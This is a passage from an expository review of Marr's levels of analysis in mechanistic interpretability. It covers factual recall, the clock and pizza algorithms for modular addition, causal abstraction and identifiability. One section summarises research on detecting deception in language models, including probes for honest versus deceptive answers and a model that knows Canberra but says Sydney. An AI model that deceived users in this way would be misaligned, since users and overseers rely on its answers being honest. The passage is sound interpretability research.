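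A successful patch shows that the copied activations are enough to change the prediction, but other parts of the network might be able to do the same. Knockouts can also be misleading. Davies and Khakzar report that removing randomly chosen parts sometimes has much the same effect as removing the proposed circuit. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) add in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a network can compensate for an intervention, so a part that seems to make no difference may normally matter.

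### The training process and the trained network

The first of these proposals was about machine learning in general. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), who worked at the AI company DeepMind, thought that debates about deep learning kept returning to the same arguments because the participants had no common framework. One of their examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. A critic might complain that DQN does not know what the paddle is in the game Breakout. This could mean that its designers gave it the wrong goal, since they rewarded it for points and not for discovering objects. It could also mean that its network is bad at representing separate objects. The distinction is useful because the first criticism calls for a change to the objective and the second for a change to the network.

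In their analysis of DQN, Hamrick and Mohamed put the goal of maximising reward at the computational level. At the algorithmic level they put Q-learning, a procedure that improves estimates of future reward from experience. The network's design and the method that adjusts its weights belong to the implementation level. This mostly describes how DQN learns, so it belongs in Nishihara's column for learning. Davies and Khakzar object that such an analysis does not address what the trained network represents or what procedure it follows.

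Hamrick and Mohamed also analysed a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. In their analysis, the goal is a compact description of the image that stays the same when an object moves, the algorithm is convolution, and the implementation is the processors. This describes a running network but not what it has learned to recognise.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026) encounter the same difficulty in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Engineers understand the chips that run a language model, its algorithm is a series of matrix multiplications, and the computational problem it solves seems to be the learning objective, which people specified. This account covers all three of Marr's levels, yet nobody can predict much of what the model does from its objective, data and architecture.

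Under McClamrock's revision of the levels, matrix multiplication is both the algorithm that the chips carry out and the means by which the model carries out some further procedure that no engineer wrote, such as finding the capital of a country. A researcher has to ask Marr's three questions again at that higher level of organisation. Keller and Eisenmann do this when they describe interpretability research as explaining behaviour at the implementation and algorithmic levels.

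Davies and Khakzar divide research on trained networks into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. In semantic interpretation, researchers look for what a network represents, using tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. In algorithmic interpretation, they look for the operations it performs, usually by finding circuits. Both belong to Marr's middle level, because an algorithm depends on the representation it uses. Someone who has found a network's features but not its operations is like a person who knows that a cash register stores decimal digits but not what it does with them.

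The division is still useful in practice. Davies and Khakzar wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, researchers had found circuits in full-sized language models only after specifying the whole algorithm in advance. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, can reveal features that nobody had thought of.

### Recalling a fact at four levels

Vilas and colleagues worked through a single ability, factual recall, at four levels. At the computational level, a fact is a triple

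$$F=(S,R,A)$$

made up of a subject, a relation and an attribute, as in (France, capital, Paris). A fact domain $\mathcal{D}$, such as political geography, is a set of these triples. The input is an incomplete triple $(S,R,\bot)$, where $\bot$ marks the missing attribute, and the output is any completion that belongs to $\mathcal{D}$. If the relation were "city in" instead of "capital", both Paris and Lyon would be correct.

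The definition describes an ideal. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia does not compute this function, just as a leaky integrator does not compute a perfect integral. The computational level should also explain why the ability exists. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a setting where users expect true answers, such as a chatbot, encourages the ability. Training on ordinary text would also encourage it, because "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is".

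At the algorithmic level, they adapted a procedure from Chughtai and others. The model raises the scores of words associated with the subject, of words associated with the relation, and of words associated with the two together. It then combines the scores and outputs the word with the highest total. With invented numbers, and with adding as the way to combine them, it might go like this:

| Source of the boost | Paris | euro | London |
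|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France and capital together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The algorithm implies a kind of error that does not follow from the definition of the task. If a model has learned almost nothing about a small country, the boosts that depend on the country are close to zero, so the word "capital" determines the answer and the model should name a famous capital. A model that looked up each fact separately would not be particularly likely to make that mistake.

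The third level contains primitives, the basic operations and representations from which a system builds its algorithms. The proposed primitive for the boosting step is a key-value memory:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here *x* is the incoming activation pattern. Each key $k_i$ detects some pattern in *x*, and the memory adds the value $v_i$ to the output when that pattern is present. The function *f* suppresses weak matches. If *x* matches the key for France with a strength of 3, and its value adds one point each to "Paris" and "euro", the result is the first row of the table.

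The implementation level specifies which parts of the network do this. Between its attention layers, a transformer has multi-layer perceptrons, each with two main tables of weights. The first table can hold the keys and the second the values. Vilas and colleagues propose testing whether some entries in the first table respond strongly to the name of a subject, and whether the matching entries in the second raise the scores of its attributes. An untrained network should not show this pattern.

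The proposal should also explain failures. A model may miss a fact because its training data did not include it or because the question's wording fails to elicit it. On the key-value account, the right value would be missing in the first case, while in the second it would be stored but no key would activate.

The level of primitives restores the level of "mechanisms" that Marr and Poggio included in 1976 and Marr later dropped. Marr's examples of mechanisms were adders and memories that an engineer could choose from, whereas a network's primitives emerge during training. Vilas and colleagues warn against confusing these primitives with the parts that engineers programmed beforehand, such as single units.

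In an appendix on whether the levels are separable, they say that computer science formally distinguishes problems from algorithms, and that the implementation is easy to recognise because researchers describe it in the vocabulary of the model's design, such as layers and attention heads. The line between algorithms and primitives, which Marr called "rather subtle", is harder to draw because researchers describe both in similar terms, and only evidence can show whether an operation is a basic building block.

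There is some reason to treat the restored level as separate. Vilas and colleagues report that key-value memories appear in models trained for different tasks, including vision, and that either perceptrons or attention layers can implement them. A primitive can therefore serve many algorithms and be implemented by different parts of a model. Dawson's level for the cognitive architecture has the same advantage. It is still unclear whether "boost the attributes of France" is a step of the algorithm or already a primitive, if a single layer does all of it at once.

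### Deception at three levels

Factual recall is a convenient example because researchers can check answers against a list of facts. He et al. chose deception, which is harder to define, and kept to Marr's three levels.

| Level | Questions about a model | How to investigate them |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What counts as lying, and what determines whether the model lies or answers truthfully? | Set criteria, vary the prompts and the training data, and build a theory that predicts when the model will deceive |
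| Algorithmic | How does the model represent the truth and an intention to deceive, and how does it combine them? | Find layers whose activations separate deceptive from honest answers, and check whether all kinds of deception use the same procedure |
| Implementation | Are these representations in particular places or spread throughout the network? | Trace the circuits that are active during deception and test whether they contribute to it |

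Zhonghao He and colleagues observed in 2024 that much interpretability research had focused on implementation, while the computational level remained "relatively underexplored". They proposed starting with a careful study of behaviour, for the same reasons that Krakauer and colleagues had given for doing so in neuroscience.

For deception, though, the computational level is hard to complete without the algorithmic one. Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have learned a false fact, or it may represent the capital as Canberra and give the wrong answer anyway. The input and output are the same in both cases, but at most the second is a lie. A definition that separates them has to refer to what the model represents. He and colleagues allow for this by including the model's internal states in their computational question, but then the computational theory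 is no longer just a function from inputs to outputs.

If a probe could read "Canberra" from the model's activations, that would suggest the model had the right answer available. But the model might not have used that information, so researchers would also need to change the representation and see whether the answer changed.

### Where the schemes disagree

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, arranged the methods in a table by level, with separate columns for cognitive science and artificial intelligence. They put explanations based on the training objective and comparisons with an ideal, such as the rules of probability, at the computational level. Behavioural experiments like those used in psychology are at the algorithmic level. Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuits are at the implementation level, next to brain scans and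 recordings from single neurons. The table below compares this arrangement with the others. A dash means that the scheme does not assign the item a level.

| Scheme | Observed behaviour | Training objective | Features and sparse autoencoders | Circuits | What "implementation" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed | — | Computational | — | — | Network design and software for DQN; processors for a convolutional network |
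| Davies and Khakzar | A separate kind of research | Part of the learning process | Algorithmic (representations) | Algorithmic (operations) | A physical or software medium |
| Vilas and colleagues | Evidence for a computational description | — | Implementation for locating features; sparse autoencoders not placed | Implementation for the parts, algorithmic for the steps | Parts of the network, at any useful scale |
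| He and colleagues | Computational | Computational | Algorithmic, but implementation for what single units respond to | Implementation | Units, weights, attention heads and layers |
| Ku and colleagues | Computational and algorithmic | Computational | Implementation | Implementation | Artificial neurons and their connections |

Sparse autoencoders are at the algorithmic level in two of these schemes and at the implementation level in another, because the features they find can support claims at both levels. The researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature could claim, at the algorithmic level, that the model represents the bridge in the same way whatever the language of the text. They could also claim, at the implementation level, that a particular direction in a particular layer carries that representation. The first claim would be wrong if the feature responded to any large red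 structure. If another copy of the model, trained from a different starting point, used a different direction, the second claim would not hold for that copy, but the first still might. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between these two levels.

Pillow is therefore right about tables that sort methods. Moving sparse autoencoders from one row to another doesn't change what a researcher would do or expect to see. The levels work better for sorting claims, as they did with recurrent networks. He et al. recommend something similar, asking researchers to say whether a study's main claim is computational, algorithmic or about implementation. Their example is a model that completes sentences grammatically. A researcher could claim that the model has this ability, that it first finds the subject and then chooses a matching verb, or that certain neurons encode whether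 the subject is singular.

Papers also differ in how they use behaviour, for a similar reason. For He and colleagues, behaviour is mainly evidence of what a system can do, while Ku and colleagues also use errors to infer how it does it, much as Rumelhart and McClelland thought psychologists should. In one of their examples, vision-language models, which process images as well as text, easily find an object with a unique feature, such as the only red shape among blue ones. They do worse when the target is defined by a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, and their accuracy falls as the number of other objects grows. They also attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, as people do when they have to take in several objects at once. Ku and colleagues infer that the models represent colour and shape separately and process the objects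 in parallel.

This is reasonable but indirect evidence about the algorithm. If parallel processing causes the errors, replacing the colour of one object in the activations should disturb reports about objects that share its features more than reports about other objects. Researchers with access to the weights could test this by patching. When a model's weights are private, outsiders may be able to study only its behaviour.

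The disagreement over what "implementation" means is the easiest to resolve. On McClamrock's view, either the processors or the matrix multiplications can be the implementation, depending on which procedure a researcher wants to explain. Hamrick and Mohamed make the same point when they say the levels can apply to a whole system or to one of its components. Confusion arises only if someone switches which system they are analyzing partway through an argument.

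The disagreement about the training objective concerns the models and not just the labels. Ku and colleagues start their computational analysis from the objective, which is known exactly, whereas Vilas and colleagues start from an ability such as factual recall, which nobody set as the training objective. A third group, He and colleagues, accepts the objective as a computational aim but thinks researchers should also describe a large model's separate abilities. They compare this to studying how an animal finds food or avoids predators, even if selection ultimately favors only reproduction. The choice matters because theories based on the objective may predict different mistakes from theories based on an ability.

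### Prompts and internal evidence

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, use the levels to argue that experiments with prompts deserve the same respect as research on a model's internals. They think that prompting works best at the computational level, where it reveals what a model can do and gives hints about why, that mechanistic interpretability works best at the implementation level, and that both contribute at the algorithmic level. For example, researchers noticed that transformers copy sequences from earlier in a text before they described the induction heads that do the copying.

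Holtzman and Tan also claim that interpretability has largely confirmed hypotheses researchers already had, whereas prompting has revealed abilities nobody was looking for. That fits what Davies and Khakzar wrote about circuits. Sparse autoencoders were meant to remedy this problem, but Holtzman and Tan consider them unreliable and cite several critical studies. Prompting, however, can miss differences between models that give the same answers by different procedures, and Holtzman and Tan grant that work on internals is better at detecting small differences of this kind.

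Their idea of a meeting point resembles Love's proposal for psychology, in which behaviour and brain activity both help researchers choose between models of a mental process. The idea is more useful than a rule that assigns each method to one level, but researchers still classify the same work differently. Holtzman and Tan cite the discovery that small networks can do clock arithmetic in different ways as an achievement at the implementation level, while Vilas and colleagues list the same study among those that describe algorithms.

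It is harder to show that using the levels has changed what researchers found. Most of these proposals use the levels to organise results that others had already obtained. Vilas and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as might be expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the editing might have worked if the researchers had first mapped a sequence of basic operations onto the circuit. This is plausible, because knowing where a fact can be read does not show how the model retrieves it. But the suggestion is hypothetical, and someone looking for a complete mechanism could have made the same suggestion without referring to Marr.

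Their example from neuroscience is stronger. Researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood what the parts did only after others proposed the steps of the computation. David Poeppel, who helped propose those steps, is also an author of the framework, so he is partly judging his own work.

Ku and colleagues describe the closest thing to a discovery about language models that came from one of Marr's levels. McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, and experiments confirmed it. This is good evidence that asking what a system was trained to do can lead to new findings. It is weaker evidence for Marr's three-way division, because the prediction did not depend on separating the algorithm from its implementation.

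## Small networks that add: one function and several algorithms, 2023–2025

Networks that do clock arithmetic are good for testing whether function, algorithm and implementation can vary independently, because researchers know exactly which function they want and can check the output for every input. In clock arithmetic, or modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number called the modulus. For example, nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. Two networks that get every sum right compute the same function, so any difference between them is in the algorithm or the implementation.

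In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and concluded that the networks place the numbers around a circle and add by rotating. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues agreed that some networks do this but reported that others, with a slightly different design, add in another way. They named the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza.

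### The clock and the pizza

Each number on a 12-hour clock face is 30 degrees past the one before, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so 420 degrees is the same direction as 60, where the number is 2.

A network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to add angles indirectly. The number at angle $\alpha$ has the coordinates $(\cos\alpha,\sin\alpha)$, and school trigonometry gives the coordinates of a sum:

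$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5) and those of 9 are (0, −1). The formulas turn these into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by how closely its direction matches that of this point. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

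The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies half-way from the centre of the circle to the edge, at 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60, so the answer is again 2. The doubling is necessary because sums with the same answer can have averages in opposite directions. The average for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210, and doubling that also gives 60. The averages for all sums that come to 2 therefore lie along one line through the centre, in two opposite slices of the pizza.

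The clock algorithm has to multiply one input by the other, whereas the pizza algorithm can use absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly equal to $\cos 2t$. The units in these networks pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, so two of them can produce an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues give a version of the pizza algorithm that uses four absolute values. For 5 + 9, it points to about 63 degrees, which is still closest to the position of 2.

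The pizza has a weakness that the clock does not share. The average of two points on a circle lies at a distance from the centre of

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|$$

which depends on how far apart they are. Two equal numbers average to a point on the edge. The numbers 5 and 9 are 120 degrees apart, which gives a length of 0.5. The numbers 3 and 9 are directly opposite, so their average is at the centre and has no direction. So is the average of 2 and 8 and that of 1 and 7, although the three sums have different answers.

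A network can get round this by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. On a circle with frequency *k*, each number is *k*/59 of a turn past the previous one. One of their pizza networks used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The average of 10 and 36 has a length of only 0.03 on the circle with frequency 17, but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two, so the network can get the answer from those. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

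Extra circles also help the clock algorithm. With 59 numbers on a single circle, neighbours are about six degrees apart, so when the right answer scores 1, its neighbours score 0.994. A second circle puts different numbers next to one another, which widens the gap between their scores.

The pizza network also developed a companion circle for each original circle, with the numbers spaced twice as far apart. The companion works best for the pairs that the original handles worst. On a 12-hour face with double spacing, 3 and 9 both land at 180 degrees, and the opposite direction gives 0, the right answer to 3 + 9. These companions contribute little to the finished network. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to compensate for the original circles' weakness, then shrank as training favoured smaller weights.

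### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences into two measures that a computer can apply to any trained network. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs. In the pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so nudging either one by the same amount has the same effect on an answer's score. In the clock, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other one is. For the correct answer to 5 + 9, the directions that raise the score fastest for the two points are 120 degrees apart. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine of the angle between these directions over many sums, so it is 1 for a perfect pizza.

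Distance irrelevance is based on a weakness of the pizza algorithm, whose score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The researchers compare how much this score varies among sums whose inputs are the same distance apart with how much it varies across all sums. In a network that uses this algorithm, distance explains most of the variation, so distance irrelevance is low.

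| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Verdict of Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

The two networks differed in their attention layers: one had fixed, equal attention weights, and the other could adjust its weights for each input. In the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with designs in between. The clock was more common when attention was strong, and the pizza was more common when it was weak. In wider networks, attention had to be stronger before the clock became the more common algorithm.

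These trained networks are an example of multiple realisation, but they also show that the algorithm depends on the hardware, which here is the network's architecture. Attention multiplies quantities more easily than the other layers do.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that seemed to run the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others, and many that used no circles. By their strict criterion, only 34 per cent of one-layer transformers had circular representations of the numbers, and at most 12 per cent of deeper ones did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites this study among others when it calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. The circle does recur, but these counts suggest that it depends on the network's design more than that phrase implies.

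### One algorithm or two?

Two papers with overlapping authors challenged the division in 2025. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem breaks a large modulus into smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can add 5 and 9 modulo 12 using their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2, which allows 2, 5, 8 and 11. Dividing by 4 leaves 1 and 1, so the answer must again leave 2, which allows 2, 6 and 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

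The number 59 is prime, so it has no smaller moduli to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency does a similar job less precisely. A neuron tuned to frequency 17 responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle with that spacing. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and when the network adds up all the responses, only the correct answer does well on every circle. If the frequencies are chosen at random, the number *m* that a network needs for modulus *n* satisfies

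$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of success and $\delta$ is the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of the correct answer's score. With $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1/10$, a network with modulus 59 needs four frequencies, and one with a modulus ten times larger needs only six.

McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They could also replace neurons with fitted sine waves without lowering accuracy, across a wide range of training settings. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs fit less well, because they use every available frequency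 (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer reduces this number to a handful.

They place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level. This has some support, since Marr included the logic of the strategy in that level. But the function does not require this strategy, because a network can, as they acknowledge, solve the task with a single frequency, though less reliably. Their abstract algorithm is a way of adding, so it is better classed as a very general description at the algorithmic level.

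The other paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes the evidence for two algorithms. The researchers grouped the first-layer neurons of each network by frequency and recorded the total input to every neuron in a group for all 3,481 sums. A clock should place each sum on the edge of a circle, while a pizza should spread the sums over a disc. The researchers found a disc in both kinds of network, including a pizza and a clock that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each case.

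The explanation takes one line of algebra. Suppose that each neuron receives a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second, both shifted by the same amount $\varphi$. Then its input is

$$\cos(\alpha+\varphi)+\cos(\beta+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin\alpha+\sin\beta)$$

The brackets contain the two points' coordinates added together, which are twice the coordinates of their average. Every neuron in the group therefore receives a mixture of the same two quantities, which the pizza algorithm uses. If the two shifts differ, the neurons' summed inputs depend on four quantities instead and lie on the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this in a network that receives the two numbers side by side. The disc is a flattened image of the doughnut, so they regard all the networks as using versions of one representation.

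They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Their results show that networks with ordinary attention are not pure clocks. However, some neurons in those networks also respond to a wave in the sum of the two numbers, which is what a clock would produce, so a network can be mostly a pizza and still be partly a clock. They themselves describe the gap in gradient symmetricity between the two designs as a "very strong difference".

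The two groups also used different tests of sameness. Zhong and colleagues treated the pattern in the output scores as the mark of a pizza, even if the circuits that produced it varied, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the representation in the first layer. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes the procedure:

| Description of the procedure | Clock | Pizza |
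|---|---|---|
| What it achieves | Adds two numbers modulo *n* | The same |
| The general method | Combines evidence from several circles | The same |
| The step on each circle | Multiplies coordinates to add the angles | Averages the points and doubles the angle |
| The operations within that step | Products of inputs | Absolute values, or something close to them |

Even the last row can be described in more detail. Zhong and colleagues had tried every input to check that the pizza's final layer doubles the angle, but they did not explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain this step by describing the layer as performing numerical integration, which adds many small contributions to approximate an area.

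Vilas and colleagues point out that choosing how much detail to include is separate from choosing one of Marr's levels, and that interpretability researchers often make this choice arbitrarily. Here, researchers can choose the amount of detail based on what they want to predict. The second row is enough to predict how many frequencies a larger modulus will need. Researchers need the third row to predict which sums will go wrong when only one circle is left, because the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock, fails on numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle.

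### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Both sides in this dispute relied mainly on patterns in scores and activations. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard set out a more direct test in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023). Under this test, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond in the same way when a researcher changes corresponding parts.

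Suppose that a network adds three numbers modulo 12, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then the third. The test goes like this:

1. Write down the algorithm with its intermediate result, *S*, which is the sum of the first two numbers.
2. Choose the activations in the network that might hold *S*. This pairing of variables with activations is the mapping.
3. Run the algorithm on two inputs. For 5, 9 and 4, *S* is 2 and the answer is 6. For 1, 2 and 8, *S* is 3 and the answer is 11.
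4. Put the *S* from 1, 2 and 8 into the run on 5, 9 and 4. The algorithm now adds 3 and 4 and gives 7.
5. Do the same to the network, by copying the chosen activations from its run on 1, 2 and 8 into its run on 5, 9 and 4. If the hypothesis is right, the network also gives 7.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

This copying is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a definite prediction of the network's answer. The prediction can rule out other hypotheses about what the chosen activations hold. If they held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would add 5 to 10 and answer 3.

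The same kind of swap could help distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. For 3 + 9, the clock algorithm's intermediate result is a full-length arrow pointing to 0, while the pizza algorithm's is an arrow of zero length. Copying the zero-length arrow into another run should leave that circle contributing nothing.

When a swap fails, however, the researcher cannot immediately tell whether the algorithm or the mapping is wrong. The natural response is to try another mapping, but with enough freedom to choose the mapping, the test becomes too easy to pass.

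### Several explanations for one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether tests like this single out one explanation, a property that statisticians call identifiability. They trained networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

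The researchers tried two methods. In the first, they found a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then interpreted it. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it. Neither method gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the causal test on one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

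A hand-built network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. The first unit adds the inputs, and the second outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network subtracts twice the second unit's value from the first's and outputs "yes" if the result is more than a half.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
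| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

Someone could interpret this network in at least three ways:

- **Exception:** the first unit means "at least one input is on", the second means "both are on", and the answer is yes if the first is true and the second false.
- **Comparison:** the units mean the same as before, but the answer is yes if they disagree.
- **Counting:** the first unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second cancels a count of two.

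All three interpretations fit the ordinary inputs, but an intervention rules out the comparison. If a researcher copies the second unit from the run on 1 and 1 into the run on 0 and 0, the units disagree, so under that interpretation the answer should be yes. The network scores −2 and answers no. The other two interpretations fit the results of every such swap if the researcher checks only whether the answer is yes or no. The scores favour counting. When the first unit comes from the run on 1 and 1 and the second from a run on 0 and 1, the score is 2, and only the counting interpretation explains why it differs from 1.

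Some of this multiplicity depends on how finely the algorithms are described, as with the clock and the pizza, and better evidence can remove some of the rest. Explanations of tiny logical functions are hard to tell apart because there are few inputs on which to compare them; "exclusive or" has only four. A larger task supplies more evidence, but a larger network also has many more candidate circuits. Uniqueness matters a good deal for identifying which algorithm a network uses, though Méloux and colleagues allow that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

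### Mappings that do the work themselves

Denis Sutter and colleagues made a more damaging argument in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm can be. They proved that without such a limit, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions.

A network that adds two numbers from 0 to 11 has 144 possible inputs. If each produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the two numbers from the pattern and look up whatever the proposed algorithm would have computed from them. It can also convert a changed value in the algorithm into a suitable pattern of activations. The algorithm then appears to match the network because the mapping does the arithmetic.

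Sutter and colleagues also tried this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". With flexible mappings, the proposed algorithm and the untrained models agreed on 100 per cent of interchange interventions, so a network can score perfectly on this test without being able to do the task.

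Most researchers already restrict their mappings to linear ones, which can pick out directions in the activations but cannot look things up in this way. Sutter and colleagues argue that this restriction needs a justification from outside the definition, not that the restricted test is uninformative. The usual justification is the assumption that networks represent features as directions, which may hold in some networks and fail in others. For the circles used in addition, a linear mapping can find the plane that contains a circle, but reading off a number also requires calculating an angle, which is not linear. A researcher who allowed only single directions might therefore miss the algorithm, but allowing any mapping could let them find whatever algorithm they liked.

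One sensible control is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If it works as well there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. Testing the mapping on inputs not used to fit it would also detect some mappings that merely act as lookup tables. Neither check proves that a mapping is right, but both make a wrong one less likely to pass.

### What it would take to be faithful

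Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is a right answer to find. In their view, a network can handle new cases only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and these leave a structure inside the network that an explanation can match or fail to match. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

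The clock algorithm would be behaviourally faithful to a perfect pizza network, since both get every sum right. But it would not be explanatorily faithful, because for 5 + 9 it gives a full-length arrow at 60 degrees, while the pizza network has a half-length arrow at 210 degrees.

This standard is stricter than agreement on outputs, but "match" still needs a mapping between the steps and the activations, so the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues raised returns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have part of an answer in their account of representation, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

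- **Information:** someone could work out the property from the activations.
- **Use:** removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** putting in the wrong information makes the network err in a predictable way.

An untrained language model may well satisfy the condition about information, since a flexible mapping can recover the input from its activations. It fails the condition about use, because it cannot do the task and so changing its activations cannot harm its performance. The condition about use still does not rule out every bad mapping, because almost any large change to a trained network's activations will harm performance. Researchers therefore also have to show that the damage is specific to the property in question.

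Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single underlying explanation of its behaviour. That need not conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues. The complete record of a network's weights and activations is unique, but nobody can understand it, and every simpler account leaves something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers must choose what to leave out, and they quote a saying that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that researchers must choose how to measure precision. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm is incomplete until it specifies both choices. An experiment can then show that the claim is false, as happened to the comparison interpretation of the network with two hidden units.

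## What problem a language model solves, 2023–2026

Researchers who studied the addition networks all knew which function the networks computed and disagreed only about how they computed it. A large language model computes, roughly, a function from any text to a sensible continuation, and nobody can write that function down. Researchers do know the training objective, which is to give a high probability to the next token in a text.

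Ku and colleagues argue that the computational level is well suited to AI because engineers write a model's training objective themselves. Researchers can therefore start from that objective, which they understand well, and reason towards behaviour they understand much less. Biologists, by contrast, have to infer from an animal's behaviour and surroundings what problem its brain evolved to solve, and they may get it wrong.

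### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) follows John Anderson in defining a problem by a system's goal, its environment and its limits on computation. For a language model, the goal is the training task of predicting each word from the words before it (autoregression), the environment is the training text, and the limits come from the network's architecture.

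They base this kind of reasoning on an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while scrub jays depend much less on hidden food. This difference alone is enough to predict that nutcrackers would do better on tests of spatial memory, and they do.

For language models, the prediction follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

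$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The second factor is how common the output is in text generally. This factor should make no difference when only one answer is possible, because the first factor is then zero for all the others. But a network's estimates are rarely that precise, and when they leave several answers possible, the more common ones have an advantage.

Suppose a user asks how many letters are in a list, and the right answer is 29. The model's evidence favours 29 over 30 by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose also, for illustration, that 30 is four times as common in text. The probability of 29 is then

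$$\frac{0.6\times 1}{0.6\times 1+0.4\times 4}=\frac{0.6}{2.2}\approx 0.27$$

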